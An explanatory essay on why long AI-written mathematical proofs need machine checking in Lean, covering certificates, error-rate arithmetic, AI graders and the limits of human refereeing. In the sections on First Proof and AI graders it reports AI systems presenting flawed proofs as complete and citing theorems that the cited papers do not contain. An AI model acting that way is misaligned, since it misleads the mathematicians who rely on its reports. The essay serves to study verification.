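# Why highly accurate AI systems still need machine-checked proofs, and how very long formal proofs are checked

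## Formal proofs, certificates and proof assistants

A formal proof is a mathematical proof in a language so precise that a computer program can check every step. People write such proofs with a proof assistant, software that supplies the language and does the checking. For decades this was slow work for specialists, who had to write out by hand every detail that an ordinary proof leaves out. In 2026 AI systems took over much of this work and produced formal proofs of famous theorems, with the proofs running to many millions of lines. No person can read such a proof in full, so whether to believe it depends on what the checking program does and what its acceptance establishes.

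### A factorization anyone can check

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne put 67 on a list of exponents p for which, he claimed, 2^p − 1 is a prime number. The number 2^67 − 1 has 21 digits: 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. More than two centuries later Édouard Lucas calculated that it is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers, but his method gave no hint of what those numbers are. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, a four-page paper that he read to the American Mathematical Society, supplied them:

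2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding the factors was hard. Cole worked out that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 on division by 1608, and searched the first sixteen million natural numbers without finding one. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2^67 − 1, because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). After narrowing the possibilities with a long series of auxiliary remainders, he arrived at a = 381,015,982,504 and b = 380,822,274,783, whose difference and sum are the two factors. Pomerance recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that even in 1970, factoring hard 20-digit numbers was barely possible. A laptop now factors Cole's number at once, but finding the factors of longer numbers is still much harder than checking them. RSA encryption depends on this difference. As Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered* explains, computers multiply two large primes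 easily but have great trouble recovering them from the product.

Checking Cole's result takes one multiplication, of a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one, which a schoolchild can do on paper. The check uses none of the theory he used to find the factors, so it would still succeed if he had guessed them or made mistakes along the way.

Cole cites a passage in which Lucas announced that, by his calculations, both 2^67 − 1 and 2^89 − 1 are composite. He was right about 2^67 − 1, but 2^89 − 1 is prime. Readers of the announcement could have told the true claim from the false one only by repeating the long calculation.

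Cole's pair of factors is a certificate, an object that lets a simple procedure confirm a claim, no matter who or what produced it. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) define a certificate as "a short, efficiently checkable object that witnesses some claim", which is similar to how cryptographers use the term.

In the well-known story of the lecture, as the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) tells it, Cole said nothing, worked out 2^67 − 1, multiplied the two factors next to it, and got the same number. When Eric Temple Bell asked him in 1911 how long the search had taken, he replied, "Three years of Sundays." *Lecture sans paroles* (ThatsMaths, 2016) traces the story to Bell, who had been Cole's doctoral student, and shreevatsa's *How Cole factored 2^67 − 1 in 1903* questions the "Sundays" claim. The factorization is a certificate, so anyone can check it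 by multiplying the factors, whether or not the story is true.

A certificate confirms only the specific claim it was made for. For example, multiplying the two factors of 2^67 − 1 shows that the number is composite, but not that the factor 193,707,721 is prime. That factor is prime, but proving it requires a separate argument.

### From factors to proofs

Most theorems have no certificate as small as a pair of numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A single solution would refute it, and anyone could check that solution by arithmetic. But no list of failed attempts can confirm it, because there are infinitely many cases, so the certificate has to be a proof that covers them all.

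Ordinary proofs make poor certificates. A mathematician writes one for other mathematicians, as a series of steps that a trained reader can see follow from earlier steps or published results. The author skips what such a reader can fill in, cites theorems without repeating their proofs, and leaves out side conditions that plainly hold, such as a denominator not being zero. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the work of reading such a proof as following the paper yourself and deciding whether you believe every line. Readers who do this gain a deep understanding of why the theorem is true, which mathematicians value at least as much as knowing that the proof is correct.

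Checking by this kind of reading, though, depends on the reader's skill and patience. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Cole had met this problem himself. He judged Paul Seelhoff's published proof that 2^61 − 1 is prime "hardly satisfactory", and accepted the result only after doing his own computation. Seelhoff's conclusion was correct, but his paper gave readers no good reason to believe it.

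A formal proof includes the details that an ordinary proof leaves out. Every symbol has a definition, every step follows from earlier ones by an explicit rule, and applying the rules takes no judgement. Side conditions that an author would accept without proof on paper must be proved, and Freer and Subramanian point out that this sometimes exposes unnoticed assumptions. Turning an ordinary statement and its proof into formal ones is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it.

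Once the rules are explicit, the work divides into searching and checking, as it did in Cole's case. A generator (a person, an AI model or a team of AI agents) searches for a proof by any means, including guesswork and brute force, and a checker applies the rules to the result. Freer and Subramanian conclude that an AI's search can be as complicated and unreliable as one likes, because the checker is small and separate. A bad generator wastes time on proofs that the checker rejects, but it does not get false theorems accepted as long as the checker is correct.

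The word "short" in their definition does not carry over to formal proofs, which can be 13 million lines long. The check is still mechanical, and the same small program does it whether the proof has ten lines or ten million.

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, illustrate what this division makes possible. They set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, equations such as x · y = y · x, imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. More than fifty people took part, many of them strangers to one another, and they contributed both handwritten arguments and the output of automated provers. A group of that size cannot rely on mutual trust, so contributors had to enter their proofs in Lean, which could check them. Lean checked a core of just under 600,000 results, and other programs derived the remaining answers from those. Organisers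 still had to review the definitions and statements by eye.

### Lean and its vocabulary

Lean is the proof assistant behind all the main cases of 2026. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013, and it is also a programming language. The claim that 2^67 − 1 is composite, with Cole's certificate attached, looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem cole : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 2^67 - 1 :=
  ⟨193707721, 761838257287, by decide⟩
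```

The first line states that 2^67 − 1 is the product of two natural numbers, a and b, both greater than 1. The second line is the proof, which supplies the two numbers and an instruction, `by decide`, to check the arithmetic. Changing one digit of either number makes Lean reject the proof.

The formal statement of a theorem is the theorem as written in the proof assistant, together with every definition it uses. The definitions matter as much as the wording of the theorem itself. Freer and Subramanian define a number n as odd when n = 2k + 1 for some k, and they prove that 3 is odd by supplying k = 1. If they had mistyped the definition as n = 2k, Lean would have accepted a proof that 4 is odd. Bolan and colleagues write that human review is the only protection against a flawed statement.

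A statement can also be formalized long before anyone has a proof. The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was still open when Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

The kernel is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof. Freer and Subramanian put its size at about 8,000 lines of code. Most of the rest of Lean exists to make proofs practical to write. Users give short commands called tactics, such as `decide`, which run programs that build the detailed proof for the kernel to check.

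An axiom is a proposition that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms. Roughly, they let a proof treat logically equivalent propositions as equal, treat objects as equal once one has decided to identify them (as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction), and take an element from any nonempty collection without specifying which. Authors can also declare their own axioms, and a theorem that depends on an added axiom is only as believable as that axiom.

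Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, the word `sorry`. It lets users sketch a long argument before filling in the parts, but any result that depends on it is unproved. This dependence is easy to overlook in a large project. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a `sorry` in one lemma, a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one, lets Lean accept every result that depends on that lemma.

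Most authors start from Mathlib, the community library of formal mathematics, rather than directly from the axioms. In March 2026 it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors, according to Freer and Subramanian. A user can apply any of these theorems without understanding its proof, because Lean checks that the theorem's conditions hold where the user applies it.

Other such systems include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath. They differ in their logic and libraries, but in each a program checks proofs from any source. Some notable results were proved in systems other than Lean. Bolan and colleagues mention the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that established that a halting Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) with five states and two symbols can run for at most 47,176,870 steps. Its final proof is in Coq.

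### Two proofs that nobody can read

In August 2026, a team of agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, most of it machine-written. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform the agents used, says this is more than five times the size of Mathlib.

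On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help, and released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean said a day later that it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

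Cole's result could be checked by hand, but checking Alpöge's means running a program on a file that another program largely wrote, and relying on the output. Hindustan Times acknowledges that this sounds circular and that Lean, like any software, has had bugs. Even a faultless check would not tell us whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true if the formal statement were subtly wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem also has the proof that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, which experts have read, but the Riemann Hypothesis has no such older proof. The quickest argument for believing that 17 million unread lines prove it would be that Claude has become very good at mathematics and seldom makes mistakes.

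## Why high accuracy does not settle whether one long proof is right

Claude's high accuracy on shorter or easier mathematics does not establish that this proof is almost certainly right. People trust doctors, reference books and calculators because they are generally reliable, and this usually works, but the reliability has to hold for the case in question. This proof is millions of lines long, Claude presented it as a success, and the problem is far harder than nearly all the problems on which anyone has measured Claude's accuracy.

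### Half a million chances to go wrong

Suppose a generator makes a mistake in a fraction e of the statements it proves, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that a proof with n statements has no mistakes is then (1 − e)ⁿ.

The 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 lemmas in Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem make roughly 562,500 statements. Imagine that the agents had written the same argument in ordinary prose, with no program to reject a bad step. The chance of a flawless proof would depend on e like this:

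| Error rate per statement | Expected errors in the proof | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 56 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.6 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.56 | 57% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.056 | 95% |
| 1 in 56,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

Even a mathematician who made only one mistake in 100,000 statements would almost never get through a proof of this length without an error. A 99% chance of making no mistakes requires an error rate per statement, e, below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸.

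A rate that low would be very hard to confirm from experience. By the "rule of three" in statistics, if N independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. To show that e is below 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, someone would need to check about 170 million statements, or about 300 proofs the size of the Fermat one, and find no errors.

The formula is a crude model because real mistakes are not independent. A generator that applies a definition incorrectly may get every lemma about it wrong and make no mistakes elsewhere. Suppose the error rate is one in 100,000 but errors come in bunches of a hundred. A proof of this size still has 5.6 errors on average, but about 95% of such proofs have none, and the rest have a hundred or more. If errors were independent, the same average rate would leave only 0.4% of proofs flawless.

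Many errors are also easy to repair. A lemma can be false as written but true with an extra condition that holds everywhere the proof uses it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. At least two expert referees graded each of the 39 solutions, and a solution still passed if it had only a few errors that were easy to correct.

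Those referees also found a pattern that makes the problem worse than the formula suggests. The AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. One solution to a problem in discrete probability relied on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work, but the referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma. The solution failed even though several of its elementary parts were correct. When errors are concentrated in the hardest steps, a generator can have a tiny error rate per statement and still get the most important statement wrong.

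### Claimed successes and admitted failures

Accuracy can also mislead because it includes the cases where a system correctly reports failure. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 attempts on open problems. It produces 10 correct proofs, presents 10 wrong proofs as correct, and reports failure on the other 980. Its reports are true in 990 of the 1,000 cases, so it is 99% accurate. But half of the 20 proofs that its users receive are wrong.

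This happens because correct proofs of hard problems are rare, so even a few false claims can equal them in number. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two, and the other four systems solved none. The test required formal verification of every solution, so false claims could not inflate the count. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Erdős problems, and human experts then evaluated the results. The experts classified 13 as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature.

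The more readily a system admits failure, the fewer false claims accompany its correct proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that a basic language model given an unsolved problem either says the problem is too hard or makes up a solution or a citation. Both behaviours appear in the eight solutions that Abouzaid and colleagues received for their fourth and fifth problems, in metric geometry and the theory of random processes. Only one of the eight was correct. In three, the system acknowledged that it had not proved the main result, and one proved a weaker theorem than the problem asked for. Another contained two false inequalities on its first page, though there were some signs that the system had noticed it had gone wrong.

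The remaining two were more dangerous. One deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. The other was presented as a complete and unconditional proof, but it applied a published result everywhere when the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with exceptions too small to count in the relevant sense. The referees wrote that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced both, and it also gave an essentially flawless solution to the sixth problem.

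The share of correct proofs varied widely in the other rounds of First Proof. In the first, in February 2026, public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. For the third, in October, the organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so that submitting nothing would score better than submitting a bad proof. The chart of scores in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, which has several models work on and check each solution, answered nine of ten problems correctly. GPT-6 Astra on its own submitted ten solutions and got seven right. Every submission from a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, contained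 major errors.

The leading systems did well, but the problems had human solutions of at most 12 pages. Three of Astra's ten solutions still failed, and its maker had a strong interest in its success. The rounds also used different problems and grading rules, so pooling them into one error rate for "AI proofs" would be a mistake.

A checker can make the proofs it accepts more likely to be right, even if the generator doesn't improve. Suppose a checker accepts all 10 correct proofs among the 20 claimed ones and rejects 99% of the 10 wrong ones. On average it accepts 0.1 wrong proofs, so about 99% of the proofs it accepts are right. Cook argues in *Automation and Validation* that, for AI work in general, a system that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if there is a way to identify the other 10%.

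How strict the checker has to be depends on how many wrong proofs reach it. Suppose another generator always returns a proof, even when it can't find a correct one, and its 1,000 attempts give 10 correct proofs and 990 wrong ones. The same checker now accepts about 10 wrong proofs along with the 10 correct ones, so half of the proofs it accepts are again wrong. If the checker accepted only one in 100,000 wrong proofs, about 99.9% of the proofs it accepted from this generator would be right.

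### Using another model as the checker

The easiest way to check a proof is to have another AI model read and grade it, and some tests of this approach are encouraging. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compared AI graders with human ones on 292 AI-written proofs, of which 36% were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 89.3% of the 292 proofs. The human baseline, calculated from a larger set of proofs that two people had graded, was 90.4%.

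Having the model grade each proof five times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy only from 89.3% to 90.8%. If the five verdicts had been independent, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. The errors were mostly on the same proofs, so repeating the grading did little to correct them.

The design of the grader also matters. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single general-purpose AI judge agreed poorly with human labels on 80 examples. Five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step, did much better on the same examples, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

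*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures, which are less favourable. It analyses submissions to a contest with ten research-level problems in number theory. Three AI models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) graded 137 prose proofs as correct, partial or having major issues. They agreed with the human verdict 66.2% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched it 39.4% of the time.

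In 7.1% of all verdicts, a model called a proof correct when the human reviewers had not. The rate among flawed proofs alone is higher, because the total includes correct proofs. No human verdict applied to more than 39.4% of the proofs, so at least 60.6% were flawed in some way, and the models passed between 7% and 12% of the flawed proofs. When Sorani and colleagues gave the models structured summaries of each proof and its supporting code, the 7.1% fell to 4.9%, but the models also rejected more correct proofs and overall agreement dropped slightly.

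The models did worse with code, some of it in Lean. Without the summaries, they agreed with the human verdict 54.2% of the time, the same score they would have got by always giving the most common verdict. A model's opinion of Lean code is no substitute for running Lean's kernel on it.

These figures are limited because the three graders were not their makers' strongest models, and the human reviewers had AI help, including summaries of the submissions, so the reviewers' verdicts were not fully independent of AI judgement. Still, a checker that passes around one flawed proof in ten is far too unreliable for the second generator above. About 99 of that generator's 990 wrong proofs would get through, compared with 10 correct ones.

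### Shared blind spots

AI graders are especially unreliable when they tend to make the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* found that all but one of the models it tested were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. This may be because whatever leads a model to write a bad step also leads it to accept that step when grading.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for competition problems that relies heavily on this kind of self-review. It writes 128 attempts at a proof, and the same model then reviews each distinct proof 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 of these reviews are usable and all the usable ones approve it. This is very effective against flaws that the model misses only some of the time. For example, a flaw it misses half the time would pass 60 independent reviews about once in 10¹⁸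 cases. But extra reviews don't help with a flaw that the model misses every time.

Searching for longer can make such flaws more likely to end up in the final answer. If no attempt passes, the system revises its best ones and tries again, for up to eight rounds. This helps it find a correct proof when it can solve the problem. But if the problem is beyond its ability, only wrong proofs whose errors the reviewer misses can pass, and each round gives the system more chances to produce one.

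The same difficulty affects studies of open problems, which have no known answer to check against. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to OpenAI models in three passes, moving to a stronger model for those still unresolved. The models produced claimed solutions to 125 of them, 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A new instance of the same model reviewed each claim, and 84% passed.

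All 17 claims from the third pass did so, although these concerned the conjectures that earlier attempts had failed to resolve. The strongest model may have written better proofs, or it may have been worse at finding the errors in its proofs. Only expert review or formal proofs could distinguish these explanations, and Jenne and colleagues say they attempted neither. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which used several AI evaluators on 82 open problems, similarly warns that the evaluators may share errors, so their agreement does not show how often they pass wrong solutions or reject right ones.

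Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers can judge proofs reliably. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of theorem proving in theoretical computer science, counted a proof as correct if at least two of three AI reviewers accepted it. One of the researchers then read 10 accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, 10 chosen at random would still all be correct about 6% of the time.

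How convincing a step sounds has no effect on whether Lean's kernel accepts it. Hindustan Times describes modern AI models as "fuzzy and statistical", while Lean's checker is an older and entirely literal kind of program. The checker can have faults, but there is no particular reason to expect them to match Claude's.

### Records from easier problems

A system's past accuracy helps in judging a new proof only if the earlier problems resemble the new one. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems did best on problems with a close relative in the literature. Three of the four systems solved a discrete geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar question. None of the four made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem. Someone who had seen only the first result would have badly overestimated the systems' chances on the metric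 geometry problem.

Accuracy records can be unreliable. Many benchmarks compare a model's final answer with an answer key, which does not test whether the model can write a correct proof, and the key may be wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's review of its own FrontierMath benchmark, a widely used test of advanced mathematics. The AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

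Models also change quickly, so a record of accuracy may describe a system no one uses any more. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a measured limitation is evidence only about one model on one date, while capabilities carry over because later models add to what earlier ones could do. That may well be true of the problems a model can solve. It is less clear that a low share of false claims carries over, since a new model may attempt harder problems and claim more.

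Their own experiment shows how hard it is to build a relevant record. They gave groups of AI agents broad research topics in optimization and physical science, and within weeks the agents had produced more notes, paper drafts and formal proofs than the two could review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate a full review would take them months, and they do not claim that all the work is correct.

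### Checking without trusting the maker

Even if an AI company had a large and relevant record for its model, outsiders would have to trust the company's account of it. During the first round of First Proof, OpenAI used a model that it was still training and that no one outside the company could test. Its chief scientist said that, based on expert feedback, at least six of its solutions had a high chance of being correct. The Sociable reported that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six.

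In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents running an internal model had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The result concerns a version of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month that independent review of the 166-page report was still incomplete, but that OpenAI had also had the proof formalized in Lean. An outsider cannot examine the model or repeat the run, but one who has the formal proof can run a checker on it without knowing anything about the model or how many attempts failed first.

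Cole's two factors had the same advantage. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) describes the resulting division of work, in which the verifier checks the long argument and people check that the short formal statement means what they intended. People can see that statement for themselves, unlike a company's internal record of its model's accuracy.

### When reliability is enough

One good objection is that people trust calculators without asking for a certificate, and they are right to. A calculator follows the same fixed procedure for every multiplication, people have compared its results with other methods many times, and a new pair of numbers is very much like the old ones. Under those conditions, past reliability is a good reason to trust a new result. The same would be true of an AI model on a kind of short, routine problem where many independent checks had found almost no errors.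 A long proof of a famous open problem is different because there are hardly any earlier examples to compare it with.

Expert testimony is a closer comparison. Mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they have not read, and *The Open Proof Corpus* reports a human baseline of 90.4%, which suggests that individual human graders make mistakes about as often as GPT-5 does. It would be inconsistent to demand certainty from AI and accept much less from people. But confidence in an established theorem usually rests on more than one person's verdict. Several experts have read the proof, others have used the result, and the author can answer questions about any step. No expert can vouch for the Riemann proof in that way. Alpöge and the Lean developers can vouch only that a program accepted it, which others can test by running the program too.

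Claude and Lean are both fallible, but Cook argues that there is still reason to trust Lean over Claude. A bug in the checker is not enough to get a false result accepted, because the proof also has to be wrong in a way that happens to trigger the bug. Suppose half of a generator's claimed proofs are wrong and the checker accepts one wrong proof in a thousand. Then only about one accepted proof in a thousand is wrong. An imperfect checker can therefore make an enormous difference, as long as it rarely fails on the proofs it actually receives. A generator that tries millions of variations until something passes could find a bug that ordinary use would never reveal, so errors in the proof and failures of the checker may not be as independent as Cook assumes.

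The best objection is that checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the effort of checking. If a model's claimed proofs were wrong one time in a million, demanding a formal proof for each would usually waste effort. Even at today's error rates, an informal proof is often good enough for a mathematician who is exploring an idea and will notice if it leads to an absurd result. Cook draws a similar contrast between a recommendation engine, where an occasional bad suggestion does little harm, and software that prevents aircraft collisions.

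It is difficult to establish that a model has become so reliable. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one in 1,000 of its claimed proofs is wrong requires checking about 3,000 of them and finding no errors. Those proofs would also have to be similar in length and difficulty to the one in question. Two main examples of proofs longer than ten million lines appeared in 2026. Building a longer record would require checking many more, even for someone who hopes to stop checking eventually.

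The objection also applies more strongly to writing a formal proof than to checking an existing one. Formalizing an argument can take a great deal of work, which a sufficiently reliable model might make unnecessary. Running the checker on a finished proof takes little work by comparison. Alpöge released his proof in Lean from the start, so a reader who relied on Claude's reputation instead of running the checker would give up much better evidence to save a little computing time.

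## Why people cannot check these proofs by reading them

Traditionally, experts check a proof by reading it and looking for mistakes. They have found serious errors in famous proofs this way, but even a few hundred pages can take them years, and they sometimes finish still unsure whether the proof is correct. The formal proofs of 2026 are more than a thousand times longer.

### Two proofs that experts did read

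Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in three days of lectures in June 1993, and several mathematicians began an intensive review. Two months in, as Anthropic recounts, one of them asked Wiles a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent about a year trying to close it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had discarded would work. He published the corrected proof, which runs to 129 pages, in May 1995.

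Reviewers took two months to find a gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the theorem was famous enough that experts were willing to spend months on the proof, and Wiles was available to answer their questions. He had missed the gap too, although he knew the argument better than anyone.

The review of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture ended less clearly. The conjecture, which dates from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. According to the mathematics magazine *Plus*, it consisted of 250 pages of conventional argument and more than three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of 12 experts, who began work in 1999 and gave up after four years. Robert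 MacPherson, an editor of the journal, said that the attempt had failed. The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, was 99% certain that the proof was correct, but the panel could not certify all of it.

Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the referees of his proof "became exhausted and quit". The proof was published in full only in 2006, nearly eight years after he submitted it, and without their complete certification.

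By then Hales had turned to proof assistants. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize both the written argument and the computer calculations. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did much of the work, which took an estimated 20 person-years and finished in 2014. The result was about half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, although one set of inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

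The referees had checked many parts carefully and found no errors, according to Cambridge University Press. The Flyspeck team later corrected hundreds of errors. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, describe most of these as small, and some may have entered when Hales rewrote the argument for the project. But the most significant error was in the most technically difficult part of the original published proof. Hales was able to repair it, so Fejes Tóth was right to be confident in the theorem, but he and the other referees had spent four years on the proof without finding the error.

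### Eighteen years at ten seconds a line

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Someone who read it instead of running Lean on it, spending ten seconds on each line, would need about 36,000 hours, or 18 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

| Formal proof | Approximate lines | Working years at 10 seconds a line | Working years at 1 minute a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck) | 500,000 | 0.7 | 4 |
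| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 18 | 108 |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 17 million | 24 | 142 |

Ten seconds is enough to check a routine line, but many lines use a definition or lemma from elsewhere in the proof, which a careful reader has to find and read too. Those lines may take closer to a minute each.

If a hundred people shared the work and each spent ten seconds a line, they could finish in about nine weeks. That would be an enormous effort, but possible for a theorem as important as the Riemann Hypothesis. But each person would have read only 1% of the proof and would have to trust the other 99 for the rest. If one reader approved a lemma and another misremembered what it said, the proof could have a gap that neither noticed.

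Reading a sample doesn't help much either. Reading a random 1% of the Fermat proof takes about 360 hours, and if the proof has only one wrong line, the reader has a 1% chance of finding it. Sampling is a good way to estimate how common errors are, but one error can be enough to invalidate a proof.

Readers' attention is also likely to fail. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, the philosophers Tanswell and Berg borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which a machine does the creative work and a person watches for its mistakes. People are bad at watching for mistakes, they argue, and a more accurate machine may make it harder, because it is difficult to stay alert for mistakes that almost never happen.

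Tanswell and Berg concede that their claim about how poorly people detect errors is too general to test directly, and they give no figures for how detection falls as a proof gets longer. But even an excellent reader who wrongly suspected only one sound line in 10,000 would have 1,300 false alarms to investigate in a proof of 13 million lines. After a thousand of these, the reader would be tempted to dismiss the next suspicious line, which might contain a real error.

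Research reviewed by Tanswell and Berg suggests that referees don't always try to check everything in a proof. In some studies they stepped back to judge the overall idea and the author's choice of tools, although eye-tracking experiments suggest that mathematicians do read line by line. Experienced referees also know where human authors tend to go wrong, but Tanswell and Berg argue that this knowledge is of little use with AI-written proofs, whose errors can be anywhere, including in routine passages that no competent mathematician would get wrong. This fits the AI systems of 2026 less well, since the First Proof referees found the routine steps meticulous and the hardest ones short on detail. A referee who knows this still has to find the hard steps before concentrating on them.

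### Too few referees

There are not enough qualified readers even for ordinary papers. When a prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908, people sent in 621 incorrect proofs in the first year. AI systems can now produce serious attempts at that rate. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error in one invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction used in the other two. A referee who spent one week on each of the remaining 719 would need about 14 working years.

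The mathematician Terence Tao points out that referees do this work voluntarily and largely without credit. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) reports that a database of Erdős problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to judge. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, objects to AI companies passing this unpaid labour on to researchers. OpenAI has had about 42% of the 719 results formalized in Lean, but reading is still the main check for the more than 400 that remain.

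### What makes formal text hard to read

A textbook can say that the square of an odd number is odd and leave the reader to multiply it out. A machine-written version in Lean might look like this:

```
theorem aux_17_3 (x : Nat) (h0 : ∃ y, x = 2 * y + 1) :
    ∃ z, x * x = 2 * z + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨y, h1⟩ := h0
  have h2 : x * x = (2 * y + 1) * (2 * y + 1) := by rw [h1]
  have h3 : (2 * y + 1) * (2 * y + 1)
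      = 2 * (2 * y * y + 2 * y) + 1 := by ring
  exact ⟨2 * y * y + 2 * y, h2.trans h3⟩
```

This invented example is far simpler than the hard parts of the Fermat proof, but it shows several of the difficulties. The name `aux_17_3` doesn't indicate what the theorem is about, and no comments explain its purpose. The theorem states a fact that mathematicians take for granted, and a long machine-written proof may prove nearly the same fact again elsewhere under another name.

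Some of the argument is also missing from the text. The tactic `ring` does algebra without showing it, so a reader has to redo it or trust the tactic. Lean's editor can display what remains to be proved after each line, which makes the proof much easier to follow, but reading it this way takes longer than ten seconds a line.

People who write formal proofs by hand have similar problems. The Flyspeck team labelled lemmas with random seven-letter codes to keep track of them as their numbering changed. One lemma, called OUIJTWY, amounts to the fact that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to 90 degrees. The project also ended up using three subtly different libraries for handling lists. Hales, who knew the proof better than any later reader would, recorded about ten thousand of his own searches for theorems while he worked.

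Even a well-organised formal proof has few of the signs that guide an expert through an ordinary paper, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls these signs "natural friction". They show where the author struggled and where a reader should slow down. He worries that AI systems polish their prose until the difficult steps look as easy as the routine ones. The problem is worse in a formal proof, because a line that contains the main idea can look just like the thousands of lines of algebra around it.

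After an AI system called Gauss formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem, Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, asked how to verify such proofs. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) thinks ideally nobody should have to go through every lemma, since avoiding this is the point of automatic theorem provers. But this works only if people can trust the tools, and he still considers human understanding the best test.

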